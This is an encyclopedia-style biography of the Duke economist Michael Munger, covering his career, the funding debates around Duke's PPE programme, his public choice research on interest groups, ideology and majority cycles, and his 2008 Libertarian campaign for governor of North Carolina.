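# Michael Munger: Career, Public Choice Scholarship and Public Teaching

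## Education, academic posts and career at Duke

Michael Munger (born 1958) is an American economist who has taught political science, economics and public policy at Duke University in Durham, North Carolina, since 1997. Scholars know him for his work in public choice, while a wider public knows him from his 2008 Libertarian campaign for governor of North Carolina and more than fifty appearances on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast.

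Public choice uses the tools of economics to study politics. It treats voters, legislators and officials as people who respond to incentives, much as other economists treat shoppers and firms. Suppose a tariff costs each of 200 million shoppers a dollar a year and brings ten manufacturers $20 million each. Each manufacturer has reason to hire a lobbyist, but opposing the tariff isn't worth a shopper's time. A public choice economist therefore expects the tariff to pass, even though the losers vastly outnumber the winners and no one involved is foolish or corrupt.

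Transaction costs are the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing on terms, making the exchange and ensuring that the other side keeps the agreement. For example, a driver might be willing to pay $10 to park in an empty driveway near a stadium, and the householder might accept $5, so both could gain from a deal. But if searching, haggling and the risk of damage cost them more in total than the $5 difference, they won't make one.

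PPE stands for philosophy, politics and economics, which Oxford University first combined into one programme of study in 1920. A PPE student studying rent control, for example, has to work out what it does to the supply of flats (economics), why a city council would vote for it (politics) and whether it is fair (philosophy).

### From Davidson College to the Federal Trade Commission

Munger earned a BA in economics from Davidson College in North Carolina in 1980, then an MA in 1982 and a PhD in economics in 1984 from Washington University in St. Louis. As a graduate student he was a research assistant at the university's Center for the Study of American Business, whose director, Murray Weidenbaum, was then writing about the costs of protecting American industry from imports. In *Toward a More Open Trade Policy* (1983), Weidenbaum, Munger and Penoyer gave essentially the public choice account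 of why import barriers are popular. They argued that a small, well-organised group gains, while consumers pay a hidden tax through higher prices, mostly without knowing it.

Cars were their first case. Imports had risen from 18 percent of American car sales in 1977 to 27 percent in 1981, and a bill with more than 200 sponsors in the House of Representatives would have made the biggest sellers use 90 percent North American parts and labour. The Reagan administration estimated that each job the bill created would cost the economy $100,000 a year. In *The High Cost of Protectionism* (1983), Weidenbaum put the hidden tax that protection as a whole imposed on American consumers in 1980 at more than $58 billion, or $255 each, a figure from an article he and Munger had written for the magazine *Regulation*. The loss to the country as a whole was smaller, because some of the money went to protected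 producers and some, through tariffs, to the Treasury.

In September 1984 Munger joined the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces federal competition and consumer protection law, as a staff economist. He stayed a year and returned to studying the car industry. In *A Time-Series Investigation into Factors Influencing U.S. Auto Assembly Employment* (1985), a statistical study, he found that the recession of 1980–82 and the high wages of American car workers were largely responsible for the rise in unemployment. He also found that imports were not a major factor, which would mean that the bill in Congress was aimed at the wrong cause.

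### An economist in political science departments

Munger's first teaching job was a visiting post in the economics department at Dartmouth College in 1985–86. His main appointments since then have all been in political science. He taught in the Department of Government at the University of Texas at Austin from 1986 to 1990 and at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) from 1990 to 1997, with tenure from 1992, before moving to Duke.

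His research subject largely explains this. The dissertation, *Institutions and Outcomes*, consists of two essays on legislative structure and its importance for understanding public policy. Legislative structure means roughly the committees and procedures that determine which bills reach a vote and in what form. Washington University suited this topic. According to the author biography in The Portobello Bookshop's *Michael C. Munger*, he studied there under Barry Weingast and under Douglass North, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1993. The centre where he worked was already publishing booklets by Weingast and others on congressional subcommittees and the control of the bureaucracy.

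Munger used the methods of economics to study Congress, and the people who knew most about Congress worked in political science. The publication list in his *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to about 2018, fits that reading. In 1986, the year he started at Texas, he and Arthur Denzau had an article in the *American Political Science Review*. By 1990 he and Jay Dow were surveying "Public Choice in Political Science" for *PS*, a journal of the political science profession. He never quite left economics, and Duke added a professorship in that field in 2001.

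At UNC he also directed the Master of Public Administration programme from 1993 to 1995. According to the James G. Martin Center's *Michael Munger*, the programme trains public servants, especially for city and county management.

### Duke: department chair, teacher, distinguished professor

Munger came to Duke in July 1997 as an associate professor. In 2000 he became a full professor and chair of the political science department. He served as chair until 2006 and again from 2007 to 2010, according to his CV and the list of appointments in Duke University's *Michael C. Munger*, though short biographies often omit the break. The Earhart Foundation paid for a sabbatical semester around the time of the break. He briefly returned as chair in 2022, at the end of about six years as the department's director of undergraduate studies.

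He has also sat on Duke's elected faculty councils. From 2014 to 2016 he was parliamentarian of the Arts and Sciences Council, advising it on its rules of procedure, a role related to his research on how rules shape votes.

Munger has received three university-wide honours for his teaching: an NAACP "Image" Award in 2003 for teaching about race in America, the Howard Johnson Award for Excellence in Teaching in 2004, and a Bass chair for undergraduate education from 2006 to 2011. In March 2024 Duke made him Pfizer, Inc./Edmund T. Pratt, Jr. University Distinguished Professor, one of the 32 appointments in Duke Today's *Duke Announces 32 New Distinguished Professorships* (2024). As of 2026 he holds that title and professorships in political science, economics and the Sanford School of Public Policy.

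### The PPE programme

Munger says he has directed Duke's PPE programme since 2010. Duke's pages are inconsistent about the starting date, but his Duke profile still listed him as director in 2026. Duke runs the programme jointly with UNC, which is about eight miles away and set up its half in 2005. UNC students take PPE as a minor, while Duke students take it as a certificate that supplements their major. Duke tells applicants that students on either campus can count courses from the other.

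Duke University's *Philosophy, Politics and Economics Certificate* requires six courses. Students start with a gateway course in the economics department, take four more with at least one from each discipline, and finish with a capstone in political science. UNC requires five courses: a gateway, one in each discipline and a capstone seminar. Duke's rationale is that political philosophers and political economists work on much the same problems, and that when their answers conflict, the conflict usually rests on a disagreement in philosophy.

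UNC-Chapel Hill's *The PPE Program* (2019) lists Karl Marx, Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and Adam Smith among the program's inspirations, which suggests that the syllabus isn't limited to free-market thinkers. Munger's own teaching can lean more toward free-market writers. For the first meeting of an economics course in autumn 2012, Munger (2012) assigned chapters of Smith, essays by the French free-trader Frédéric Bastiat and Leonard Read's "I, Pencil", a short piece on how no single person knows how to make a pencil. Each Monday class began with a quiz on a podcast or recorded lecture.

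In 2015, Munger and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, the philosopher who ran the UNC side, published a PPE anthology with two other editors. By 2018, UNC's minor had tripled in six years to more than 350 students.

### The Public Choice Society and two journals

From 1996 to 1998, Munger was president of the Public Choice Society, an association of economists and political scientists with members in 16 countries. The president presides over the annual meeting and addresses it, as Munger did in San Francisco in March 1998. He and Richard Potthoff later published an article on scheduling panels at the society's meetings by integer programming, a mathematical method for finding the best arrangement when each item must go wholly into one slot.

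From 2005 to 2009 Munger was an editor of *Public Choice*, the field's journal. Duke's profile calls the post "North American Editor", but his CV and an earlier version of it from about 2011 both list him as "World" editor, responsible for everywhere outside Europe. Such an editor decides which submissions to send for review, chooses the specialists who referee them, and then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for revisions. Over several years those decisions affect which questions researchers in the field consider good ones. Munger also published in the journal, and he and Dennis Coates won its Duncan Black prize for the year's best paper with a 1995 article on careers in the House of Representatives.

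Munger has co-edited *The Independent Review* with Christopher Coyne since February 2013, under editor-in-chief Robert Whaples. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank in Oakland, California, publishes the journal.

### Institutes, grants and the argument about donors

Munger is a senior fellow of the Independent Institute, and by about 2018 he held the same title at the American Institute for Economic Research in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. He has also been an adjunct scholar of the libertarian Cato Institute. He helped run week-long symposia for graduate students eight times between 1999 and 2015, with support from Liberty Fund, an Indianapolis foundation. In 2018 the Institute for Humane Studies, which supports classical liberal scholars, gave him its outstanding alumnus award. Despite these ties, he sided with a federal regulator in 2014, when he joined other public choice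 scholars in a Supreme Court brief that backed the Federal Trade Commission, his former employer, against North Carolina's board of dental examiners.

His CV also has a selection of outside grants. A principal investigator is the researcher who answers for the money; co-investigators share it.

| Funder | Years | Amount | Munger's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Endowment for the Humanities | 2008 | $1.8 million (matching) | Co-investigator |
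| Center for Excellence in Higher Education/ARI | 2015–2021 | $1,000,000 | Principal investigator, for Duke's PPE programme |
| National Endowment for the Humanities | 2005 | $600,000 | Co-investigator |
| Thomas Smith Foundation | 2012–2016 | $500,000 | Principal investigator, for "Introduction to Capitalism" |
| National Science Foundation, five grants | 1998–2010 | $298,000 in all | Principal investigator on three |
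| Robert W. Johnson Foundation | 1994–1996 | $107,000 | Consultant |
| Local government contracts | 1991–1995 | $78,000 | Principal investigator |
| Resources for the Future | 1991–1992 | $28,000 | Co-investigator |
| Muskie Foundation | 1994 | $12,000 | Co-investigator |
| Templeton Foundation | 1998–1999 | $11,500 | Not stated |

Federal agencies provided about $2.7 million of this, most of it shared. The two largest private grants, totaling $1.5 million, went to teaching, and critics object to private money for teaching. "ARI" usually stands for the Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes the novelist Ayn Rand, whose philosophy, Objectivism, bases morality on rational self-interest.

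An earlier grant had a similar origin. Price, in *Even before Paul Ryan, Ayn Rand was subject of an academic boom* (2012), reported that the charitable arm of BB&T, a North Carolina bank, had joined with the Anthem Foundation, another promoter of Rand's work, to fund Duke's PPE programme and UNC's philosophy department. BB&T's gifts elsewhere could carry heavy conditions. The American Association of University Professors described a 2008 agreement at Western Carolina University that required anyone teaching a new course on capitalism to have a "positive attitude towards" Objectivism. Meredith College turned down a $420,000 gift in 2005 after its faculty voted against it. But professors at North Carolina State University, which accepted $200,000 a year for ten years, told Price that students should meet Rand's ideas and judge them for themselves. Price did not report the terms at Duke, so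 the Western Carolina agreement is evidence only of what BB&T sometimes asked for.

Larger sums went to the UNC half of the programme. In 2018 the Charles Koch Foundation, the libertarian industrialist's charity, pledged $3.4 million, including about $1.8 million to fund two new tenure-track posts for six years. This brought its total for PPE since 2010 to $4.37 million. UNC-Chapel Hill specified that the gift was for its own campus, not Duke. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Carolina's Philosophy, Politics and Economics Society receives $3.2 million grant* (2025) announced money from the John Templeton Foundation for research and workshops.

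Duke also took $5 million in Koch money for a separate Center for the History of Political Economy. A 2018 guest column in the Duke Chronicle, *Duke is getting Koch money. That should worry you*, argued that the foundation's right to withdraw at thirty days' notice gave it an implicit veto over what the centre did. The following year, critics also objected to the funding of Munger's own programme, PPE. In The Daily Tar Heel's *What Koch Foundation money means for the Universities that receive it* (2019), Jasmine Banks of the campaign group UnKoch My Campus described that funding as part of a political strategy for North Carolina. Sherryl Kleinman, an emeritus professor of sociology at UNC, worried that people who take a donor's money may start shaping a programme to please the donor without noticing.

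Munger answered that the critics had a double standard, because they objected much less to donors such as George Soros or David Rubenstein, a large giver to Duke's public policy school. He told the paper that donors almost always have some influence, and that the test is whether the money pays for something the faculty wanted anyway, through a transparent, faculty-led process. He thought PPE passed this test because its recruits were "people the philosophy department would have hired anyway", and he attributed the objections at UNC to ideological bias.

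The test is a fair answer to the claim that donors were picking the professors. It is a weaker answer to Kleinman, because a department's view of whom it would have hired anyway can shift towards what its donors like. Money for two posts also helps decide which field grows, regardless of who fills them. The openness requirement is the part an outsider could check, but Duke, as a private university, does not have to release its gift agreements under public-records law.

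## Research on interest groups, ideology and collective choice

Munger's work on protectionism as a student explained why small, organised groups win, but not why legislators so often turn them down. He took up that question with Arthur Denzau, an economist at Washington University, in the 1986 article that began his career in political science. In this literature, an interest group is an organised body that tries to influence policy, for example by contributing to campaigns.

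### What a legislator's help costs

Denzau and Munger (1986), in *Legislators and Interest Groups*, treated policy as something that legislators supply in exchange for political support. Interest groups offer campaign contributions for policies that make them richer, and voters offer votes for policies closer to the ones they want. Legislators want re-election, so they need both, but they have limited effort to spend on getting them.

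A legislator can lose votes by helping an interest group. The policy may annoy constituents, and the work takes time the legislator could have spent winning votes in other ways. The supply price is the contribution that just makes up for those losses. It is lower for a legislator on the relevant committee, who can deliver the same policy with less effort, and higher for one whose constituents object.

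As a hypothetical example, suppose a dairy group wants a higher support price for milk, and $1,000 of advertising wins a legislator 50 votes. Replacing a lost vote would then cost $20.

| Legislator | Votes lost at home | Votes lost through effort | Supply price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent district, on the agriculture committee | 50 | 100 | $3,000 |
| Indifferent district, off the committee | 50 | 600 | $13,000 |
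| Hostile district, on the committee | 2,000 | 100 | $42,000 |
| Dairy district, on the committee | −1,000 | 100 | −$18,000 |

The legislator from the dairy district gains votes from the policy and would work for it unpaid. A group with $5,000 to spend will therefore go to the committee member whose voters don't care about the policy. It won't approach the member from the hostile district, so the voters there affect policy without being organised. Denzau and Munger held that unorganised interests get represented in this way.

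The result depends on what voters know and how many votes advertising can win, and the article considers two extreme cases. If advertising wins no votes, because voters are already fully informed, no contribution can make up for votes lost at home. If voters know only what campaigns tell them, the 2,000 hostile voters never hear about the milk policy and their legislator's price falls from $42,000 to $2,000. Even then, according to Wikisum's *Denzau and Munger*, a set of anonymous graduate students' notes on the article, challengers and the press have their own reasons to expose an incumbent who has gone against constituents' wishes.

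This protection covers only voters who would change their vote over the issue. A shopper who loses a dollar a year to a tariff almost certainly wouldn't, so lobbyists can win the support of that shopper's representative with a small contribution. The model therefore fits the older account of why tariffs pass, and it also predicts that lobbyists will go to legislators whose constituents wouldn't change their votes over the issue.

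Some evidence supports that prediction. *Elections and the Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Morton and Cameron 1992) surveyed the research of the time and found little sign that contributions affected roll-call votes in general. Money did seem to matter on narrow benefits and on issues the public couldn't easily see, where legislators have least to fear from voters. The paper also cited work by Kevin Grier and Munger showing that groups gave more to members of the committees that handled their business.

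Morton and Cameron criticised Denzau and Munger for assuming, like many others, a formula that turned campaign spending into votes, instead of deriving it from the choices of individual voters. In the dairy example, the formula is that $20 of spending buys one vote, and every price in the table depends on it. Morton and Cameron nevertheless credited the article with making clear that voters may punish politicians for favours to groups. Several later models left that possibility out, including one that Munger wrote with Melvin Hinich in 1989.

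Later research has challenged the model from opposite directions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, argued that contributions are a form of political participation and don't buy policy. If so, talk of a price is misleading. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied nearly two thousand policy issues and concluded that organised interests, business groups above all, have a substantial influence beyond what average citizens want. *Organized Interests and the Mechanisms behind Unequal Representation in Legislatures* uses their result as evidence of unequal representation. Gilens and Page's result doesn't refute Denzau and Munger, since voters may have been indifferent on many of those issues, but it suggests that the protection described in the model is often weak.

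### Who turns out and which industries give

If campaign money wins votes, it may do so partly by getting people to the polls. Political scientists had often found slightly higher turnout in close elections. One explanation was that people vote when they think their vote might decide the result, but theorists had begun to doubt this because the chance is tiny even in a tight race in a district with 200,000 voters. The alternative was that candidates and parties work harder in close races and so bring more people out to vote.

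Cox and Munger (1989), in *Closeness, Expenditures, and Turnout in the 1982 U.S. House Elections*, tried to separate the direct effect of a close race on voters from its effect through the efforts of political elites. They combined federal and state records of campaign spending in House, Senate and governors' races. Including the bigger races was sensible, because a voter who turns out for a Senate race will usually vote in the House race too. They concluded that closeness affected turnout in both ways, and they estimated how much spending on Senate and governors' races added to House turnout.

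The part of that conclusion about elites has held up better than the rest. Comparing districts in a single year can't rule out that close districts simply contain different people. In *Reevaluating Competition and Turnout in U.S. House Elections*, Moskowitz and Schneer (2019) followed the same voters as their districts became more or less competitive, and estimated that the effect on turnout was near zero. They found that residents of competitive districts differ from other people in ways that predict voting, and that few voters know whether their House race is close. Two field experiments that changed people's beliefs about closeness didn't raise turnout either.

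Campaign spending rises in close races, but whether it explains the higher turnout in those races is still unsettled, partly because campaigning also changes how close a race is. Miller (2025) therefore estimated turnout, competitiveness and campaign effort together in *Motivated or Mobilized?*, which studies presidential elections, where turnout is much higher in battleground states than elsewhere.

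Munger also studied why some industries give much more to political campaigns than others. Most researchers had studied which politicians receive a group's money. In *The Determinants of Industry Political Activity, 1978–1986*, Grier, Munger and Roberts (1994) totaled each industry's contributions over five election cycles from corporate political action committees, the funds through which companies' managers and shareholders give to campaigns. They then related the totals to what each industry stood to gain from government and to how easily its firms could act together.

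Both mattered. The idea that acting together is difficult comes from an argument the economist Mancur Olson made in 1965. If a tariff helps every steel firm, each firm would like the others to pay for the lobbying. Three firms can watch for shirkers more easily than three thousand can. Other tests on business have found less support for Olson's argument, because firms are more active in politics than it predicts.

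### The spatial model and the majority cycle

In the dairy example, voters either like or dislike a policy. Most of Munger's work with Hinich, a mathematician and political scientist at the University of Texas, used more detailed spatial models. These place voters and candidates at points on one or more policy dimensions, and each voter prefers the nearest candidate.

In an election where the only issue is a town's school budget, five voters might want to spend $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $60 million and $90 million. A candidate who proposes $30 million beats any rival who proposes a different amount. If the rival proposes the average, $42 million, the three voters who want to spend the least all prefer $30 million. The voter in the middle is the median voter, and two candidates who care only about winning should both end up at that voter's position.

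This tidy result breaks down once there are several things to decide. Suppose three councillors must choose one project, a park, a library or a road:

- Ann prefers the park, then the library, then the road.
- Bob prefers the library, then the road, then the park.
- Carla prefers the road, then the park, then the library.

Ann and Carla vote for the park over the library. Ann and Bob vote for the library over the road. Bob and Carla vote for the road over the park, so each option loses to another. Each councillor has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

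Whoever controls the order of voting here can control the result. If the chair first sets the library against the road, the library wins and then loses to the park. If the chair starts with the park against the library, the park wins and then loses to the road. Asking which project the council "really" wants makes little sense, because whichever project is named, a majority prefers another.

Cycles can't happen in the school-budget case, because all five voters line up along one scale and like a proposal less the further it lies from their own position. With two or more scales, cycles usually become possible, and in theory a majority can almost always find some package that beats the current one. Real politics looks much more stable than that, and Hinich and Munger thought ideology was a large part of the reason.

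### Ideology as a shared shortcut

Hinich and Munger set out their theory in a 1992 article, "A Spatial Theory of Ideology", and a 1994 book, *Ideology and the Theory of Political Choice*. They use "ideology" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean a simple shared dimension from which voters infer a party's positions on many issues. A voter who hasn't read a party's manifesto but knows that the party is on the left can still make a fair guess about its tax policy.

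The formula for that guess is:

*w* = *b* + *v*π

Here *w* is where the voter expects the party to stand on an issue, *b* is current policy and π (pi) is the party's place on the ideological scale, where zero means no change. The term *v* is how far the voter expects policy on that issue to move for each step along the scale. Each issue has its own *b* and *v*.

Suppose a government now spends $1,000 a head on welfare and the same on defence. A voter expects each step to the right to cut welfare by $100 and raise defence by $50. Party A stands two steps to the left and Party B one step to the right.

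| Party | Ideology (π) | Expected welfare spending | Expected defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | $1,200 | $900 |
| B | +1 | $900 | $1,050 |

The voter would like $1,100 spent on welfare and $1,100 on defence. Party A differs from this by $100 on welfare and $200 on defence, and Party B by $200 and $50. A standard way to measure distance in these models is to square the differences and add them. This gives 50,000 for A and 42,500 for B, so the voter chooses B.

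A neighbour might want the same spending but think ideology reveals nothing about defence, so that *v* for that issue is zero. The neighbour expects $1,000 of defence spending from either party. The totals become 20,000 for A and 50,000 for B, and the neighbour votes for A, unlike the first voter, because the two infer different defence spending from the same party labels.

In the simple median-voter model, a party can choose its position on each issue separately to win the most votes. Here neither party can offer more welfare and more defence together, because voters wouldn't believe it. Bundling the issues this way returns the contest to something like a single scale, on which stable majorities are possible again.

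Parties also have reason to keep their positions apart. Morton and Cameron objected that candidates in standard spatial models cannot commit themselves, so a rational voter should discount their promises. A stable ideology is one way to make promises credible, because a party that has held its position for decades would lose its reputation if it moved suddenly to the centre. William Dougan and Munger had made a similar argument about individual legislators in 1989.

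The theory relies heavily on voters' understanding of ideology, though. The political scientist Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that few Americans organised their opinions along a left–right scale or used its vocabulary with any confidence. If he was right, *v* will vary widely between voters and often be close to zero, in which case the label carries little information. Hinich and Munger could reply that a rough guess is enough for a vote. But if every voter can have a different *v*, the theory can fit almost any election after the fact, unless someone measures *v* beforehand.

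The formula also takes the ideological scale as given. A new issue such as immigration can split parties that had been united on taxes, and the formula can't predict which side each will take. Hinich and Munger knew this, and with Scott de Marchi they applied their approach to the 1993 Canadian election, in which a Quebec separatist party became the official opposition and the left-right divide alone explained little. In 2008 they published a separate model of how new issues enter politics.

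### Rules, experts and government failure

Munger turned this research into three textbooks. *Analytical Politics* (1997), written with Hinich, teaches the spatial model from the basics. It mainly argues that political outcomes depend on both preferences and institutions. In the example of the three councillors, changing the order of votes leads to a road instead of a park, even though the councillors and their preferences stay the same.

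*Analyzing Policy* (2000) deals with the work of officials who advise governments. A society can leave a decision to markets, politics or experts, and Munger argued that many apparent disagreements over policy are about which of these should decide. For example, an economist may show that charging drivers to enter a city centre would cut delays at low cost, but the council may still vote against it. More accurate calculations wouldn't settle whether the economist or the council should have the final say.

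*Choosing in Groups* (2015), written with Kevin Munger, revises the earlier book with Hinich and puts more weight on what people must settle before they vote, namely which matters the group will decide and by what rule. Because no rule reliably reveals a group's will, the Mungers judge rules by whether members have good reason to accept the results, including those they dislike.

How much this should worry a supporter of democracy depends on how common cycles are. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that they make "the will of the people" an empty phrase, and that elections are useful mainly for removing bad rulers. Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's historical cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and concluded that almost none of them was a real cycle. Some of Munger's own work also suggests that the problem is limited. In 2005, he and Richard Potthoff argued that uncertainty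 about candidates can give voters oddly shaped preferences but can't by itself produce a cycle. They suggested this might help explain what happened to Ross Perot, who ran for president as an independent in 1992. Cycles are certainly possible in theory, but that is weak evidence that any particular majority arose only because of the voting procedure.

In "The Anatomy of Government Failure" (2015), Munger and William Keech fitted cycles into a broader account of government failure. Economists have long listed market failures, such as pollution that a factory doesn't pay for, and many once went straight from finding one to recommending that government correct it. Keech and Munger wanted to analyze government failure just as carefully. It occurs when government action, or the way government decides, leaves people worse off than a feasible alternative would. The car bill of the early 1980s, with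 its high cost for each job, would have been a failure of substance. A council whose choice depends on the order of voting has a failure of procedure, even if the road it chooses turns out to be a good one.

The word "feasible" matters most in that definition. Comparing a real government with an ideal market, or a real market with an ideal government, proves nothing. Munger gave a popular version of this point in a 2014 essay, which told readers to replace "the State" with "politicians I actually know" in any sentence about what the State should do. It is a good test, provided that people who favour markets also apply it to their own sentences, substituting companies they actually know.

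Munger (2026), in *The Eighteenth Brumaire and Collective Wrongs*, applied the argument to populism. He began with Karl Marx's 1852 account of how Louis Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, won over the discontented French poor. Munger thought Marx had understood the discontent but got the remedy wrong. Marx wanted workers to own all labour collectively. Munger argued that a right needs an identifiable owner who can use it and exclude others, so a right that belongs to everyone ends up controlled by an agent acting in everyone's name. That agent would have to know what is best for all and be willing to do it, and Munger held that no one meets either condition. His criticism extends to the present-day political right, which he accused of seeking total control over questions of gender, race and religion.

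The majority cycle strengthens this argument, because even a saintly and perfectly informed leader couldn't carry out the will of Ann, Bob and Carla. As a case against all collective ownership, however, the argument would also rule out pension funds and housing co-operatives, which hold property for many people through agents. Many of these work tolerably well because members can inspect the accounts, vote out the managers or leave. Bonaparte's supporters had no way to remove him once he had made himself emperor.

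### The dispute over *Democracy in Chains*

If majorities can be arbitrary and agents can't be trusted, it is natural to want constitutional limits on both. James Buchanan, the main founder of public choice and winner of the 1986 Nobel Prize in economics, spent his career on that idea. Nancy MacLean, a historian at Duke, gave a much darker account of the idea's history in *Democracy in Chains* (2017).

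MacLean traced Buchanan's programme to the University of Virginia in the late 1950s, when the state's leaders were resisting the Supreme Court's order to desegregate schools. She presented his economics as a defence of wealthy property owners against democratic majorities and linked it to John C. Calhoun, the South's leading defender of slavery before the Civil War. In her account, Charles Koch later based a campaign to change the rules of American government on Buchanan's ideas, and its backers worked by stealth because they knew most voters would reject their aims.

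Munger, a former president of the society that Buchanan helped found, replied in *The Independent Review*. He called the book "speculative historical fiction" and argued that MacLean had filled gaps in the record with motives of her own making. He also thought she had the theory backwards. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock looked for rules that everyone could agree to before knowing who would win under them. Every constitutional democracy limits majorities, and some of those limits protect minorities from segregationists.

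Other critics examined MacLean's quotations. Russ Roberts of EconTalk pointed to a passage in which the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that weaker checks and balances would raise the chance of both very good and very bad outcomes. MacLean quoted only the part about good outcomes, which made Cowen's warning read like a recommendation.

MacLean stood by the book. She described the criticism as a co-ordinated attack by academics with ties to Koch money, and said her critics had avoided her main argument. The Koch foundation had funded the PPE programme Munger directed, and he was replying in a journal he co-edited. Those are reasons to check his claims, but they don't affect whether she truncated Cowen's sentence.

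Judgements from outside that circle were mixed. The book was a finalist for the National Book Award, and the historian Bethany Moreton praised it in the *Boston Review*. Henry Farrell and Steven Teles, political scientists who said they did not share Buchanan's ideology, thought the critics were broadly right. The historians of economics Jean-Baptiste Fleury and Alain Marciano reviewed it at length in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018 and found that the evidence didn't support its portrait of Buchanan. The link to Calhoun is especially weak, because Buchanan named the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell as his inspiration.

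Buchanan's record in Virginia is harder to defend. In 1959, while the state was looking for ways around desegregation, he and his colleague Warren Nutter circulated a paper that made an economic case for publicly funded private schooling. They presented it as a matter of efficiency and choice, and it doesn't show that they wanted segregated schools. But a rule that requires everyone's agreement before anything changes gives a veto to those who are already doing well, which in Virginia in 1959 meant white citizens. Munger has since written a chapter on why Buchanan thought reform must start from the status quo. The objection applies most strongly to that view, and it doesn't depend on MacLean's account of anyone's motives.

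## The 2008 campaign for governor of North Carolina

Munger ran for governor of North Carolina in 2008 as a Libertarian while chair of his department at Duke. The Libertarian Party wants less government in both economic and personal life. His opponents were Beverly Perdue, the Democratic lieutenant governor, and Pat McCrory, the Republican mayor of Charlotte. The state's election law fell far short of Buchanan's ideal of rules agreed by everyone, because Democrats and Republicans had written it and smaller parties had to follow it.

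### Getting on the ballot

Ballot access means the legal conditions a party must meet to have its candidates printed on the ballot. For 2008, a new party in North Carolina needed 69,734 signatures from registered voters, equal to 2 percent of the turnout in the last election for governor. Local election boards always threw some signatures out, so canvassers collected at least 100,000, according to INDY Week's *Ballot access battle*.

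A party that qualified for the ballot stayed on it only if its candidate for governor or president then won at least 2 percent of the statewide vote. If both fell short, the party lost its place on the ballot in every race, including those for town council, and had to start collecting signatures again.

New parties had once qualified for the ballot much more easily, as the North Carolina Supreme Court recounted in *Libertarian Party of North Carolina v. State of North Carolina* (2011). From 1935 to 1981 they needed only 10,000 signatures, and the 2 percent signature rule dates from 1983. Keeping a place on the ballot had been harder, because the legislature raised the share of the vote a party needed from 3 percent to 10 after the segregationist States' Rights Party won 8.8 percent in 1948. Only the American Party ever reached that share, in 1968. The legislature cut it to 2 percent from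 January 2007, and without that change Munger's campaign would have had little chance of keeping his party on the ballot.

The Libertarian candidate for governor in 2004 had won 1.5 percent of the vote, so the state decertified the party in August 2005. Munger later told Carolina Journal that the state also changed 13,000 registered Libertarians to unaffiliated voters against their will. The party began petitioning again and qualified on 22 May 2008. Five people collected more than 85,000 of the signatures. One judge put the cost of the effort at almost $130,000, while Munger spoke of a quarter of a million. Either way, most of the campaign's money was spent before the campaign began. In Duke Today's *What I Learned Running for Governor* (2008), Munger compared the major candidates to sprinters who arrive rested for the 100-yard dash, while the Libertarian "has to run a marathon and then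 run the 100-yard dash".

### The lawsuit

A month after losing its status in 2005, the Libertarian Party sued the state, arguing that the rules violated the North Carolina constitution. The Green Party, which had never qualified, joined the suit in 2006. A trial judge ruled against both parties on 27 May 2008, five days after the Libertarians got back on the ballot. They lost again on appeal in 2009, by two judges to one, and in the state Supreme Court in 2011.

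Much of the case concerned how closely a court should examine such a rule. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the rule serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than necessary. The Supreme Court held that this test applies only to severe burdens, and that the 2 percent requirement wasn't severe. Parties had more than three and a half years to collect signatures, signers didn't have to support the party, and small parties had met the requirement eight times in five elections. The court even counted Munger's result against the party, as a sign that the party "may have turned a corner in popular support".

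Those facts show that a determined party can meet the requirement, but not that the state needed one so high. Justice Paul Newby, dissenting, pointed out that the state's own elections director thought 1 percent would have been enough and could recall no legislative study behind the 2 percent figure. In the North Carolina Court of Appeals' *Libertarian Party, et al v. State, et al* (2009), Judge Calabria had objected that a Libertarian who wanted to run for a small-town office under the party's name needed nearly 70,000 signatures from around the state. The same person could run as an unaffiliated candidate with signatures from 4 percent of the town's voters, and the state couldn't explain why only the party label might confuse people.

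Munger told a Duke Chronicle reporter that he had been an expert witness for the Green Party on campaign finance and a witness for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in state court, where "the decision went against us". The ACLU case was probably this suit, since ACLU lawyers represented the Greens in it.

### Why he ran

Munger was a lifelong Republican until about 2003. In a public radio interview, *Michael Munger, Libertarian candidate for Governor*, he told Olsen that the party had changed and he hadn't, citing the Patriot Act, pork-barrel spending and the war in Iraq. The Libertarians asked him to run for governor in 2004, but he would have had to change his registration about a year earlier. Learning how restrictive the state's rules were gave him a second reason to run, and corruption in the legislature gave him a third. Jim Black, a Democrat and former House speaker, was in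 prison by the time of the campaign.

Munger called the two major parties a cartel, which in economics means firms that agree not to compete. He thought North Carolina's parties had both moved to the centre, as the spatial model predicts. Because no rival could enter, they then auctioned off particular policies to raise money. He cited research comparing states, which found less corruption and more responsive major parties where a third party won 3 or 4 percent of the vote. This comparison can't show whether the third parties caused the difference, since an honest legislature may also be more willing to let competitors onto the ballot.

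### The platform

Munger told INDY Week, a progressive newspaper in Durham, that he was "the liberal candidate in the race", and on several issues he was. He promised to halt executions on his first day in office and commute every death sentence to life without parole. He argued that the death penalty denied equal protection of the law to poor and black defendants with bad lawyers, who faced a real risk of execution while the state hardly ever executed wealthy white people.

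Munger supported same-sex marriage, a subject he said Perdue avoided. He saw marriage as a contract, so he thought the state couldn't refuse it to two consenting adults or make a church perform the ceremony. Perdue and McCrory took similarly hard lines on immigration. Munger wanted strong border enforcement too, but he would have opened the state's universities and community colleges to the children of illegal immigrants. He also wanted to decriminalise possession of small amounts of marijuana, let public employees bargain collectively and make the income tax more progressive.

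Munger stood to Perdue's right on the size of government. He wanted lower taxes and no special subsidies to attract companies, and he mocked her support for free community college, arguing that somebody else would be paying for it. He also opposed involuntary annexation, which lets a city take in and tax neighbouring land without the owners' consent.

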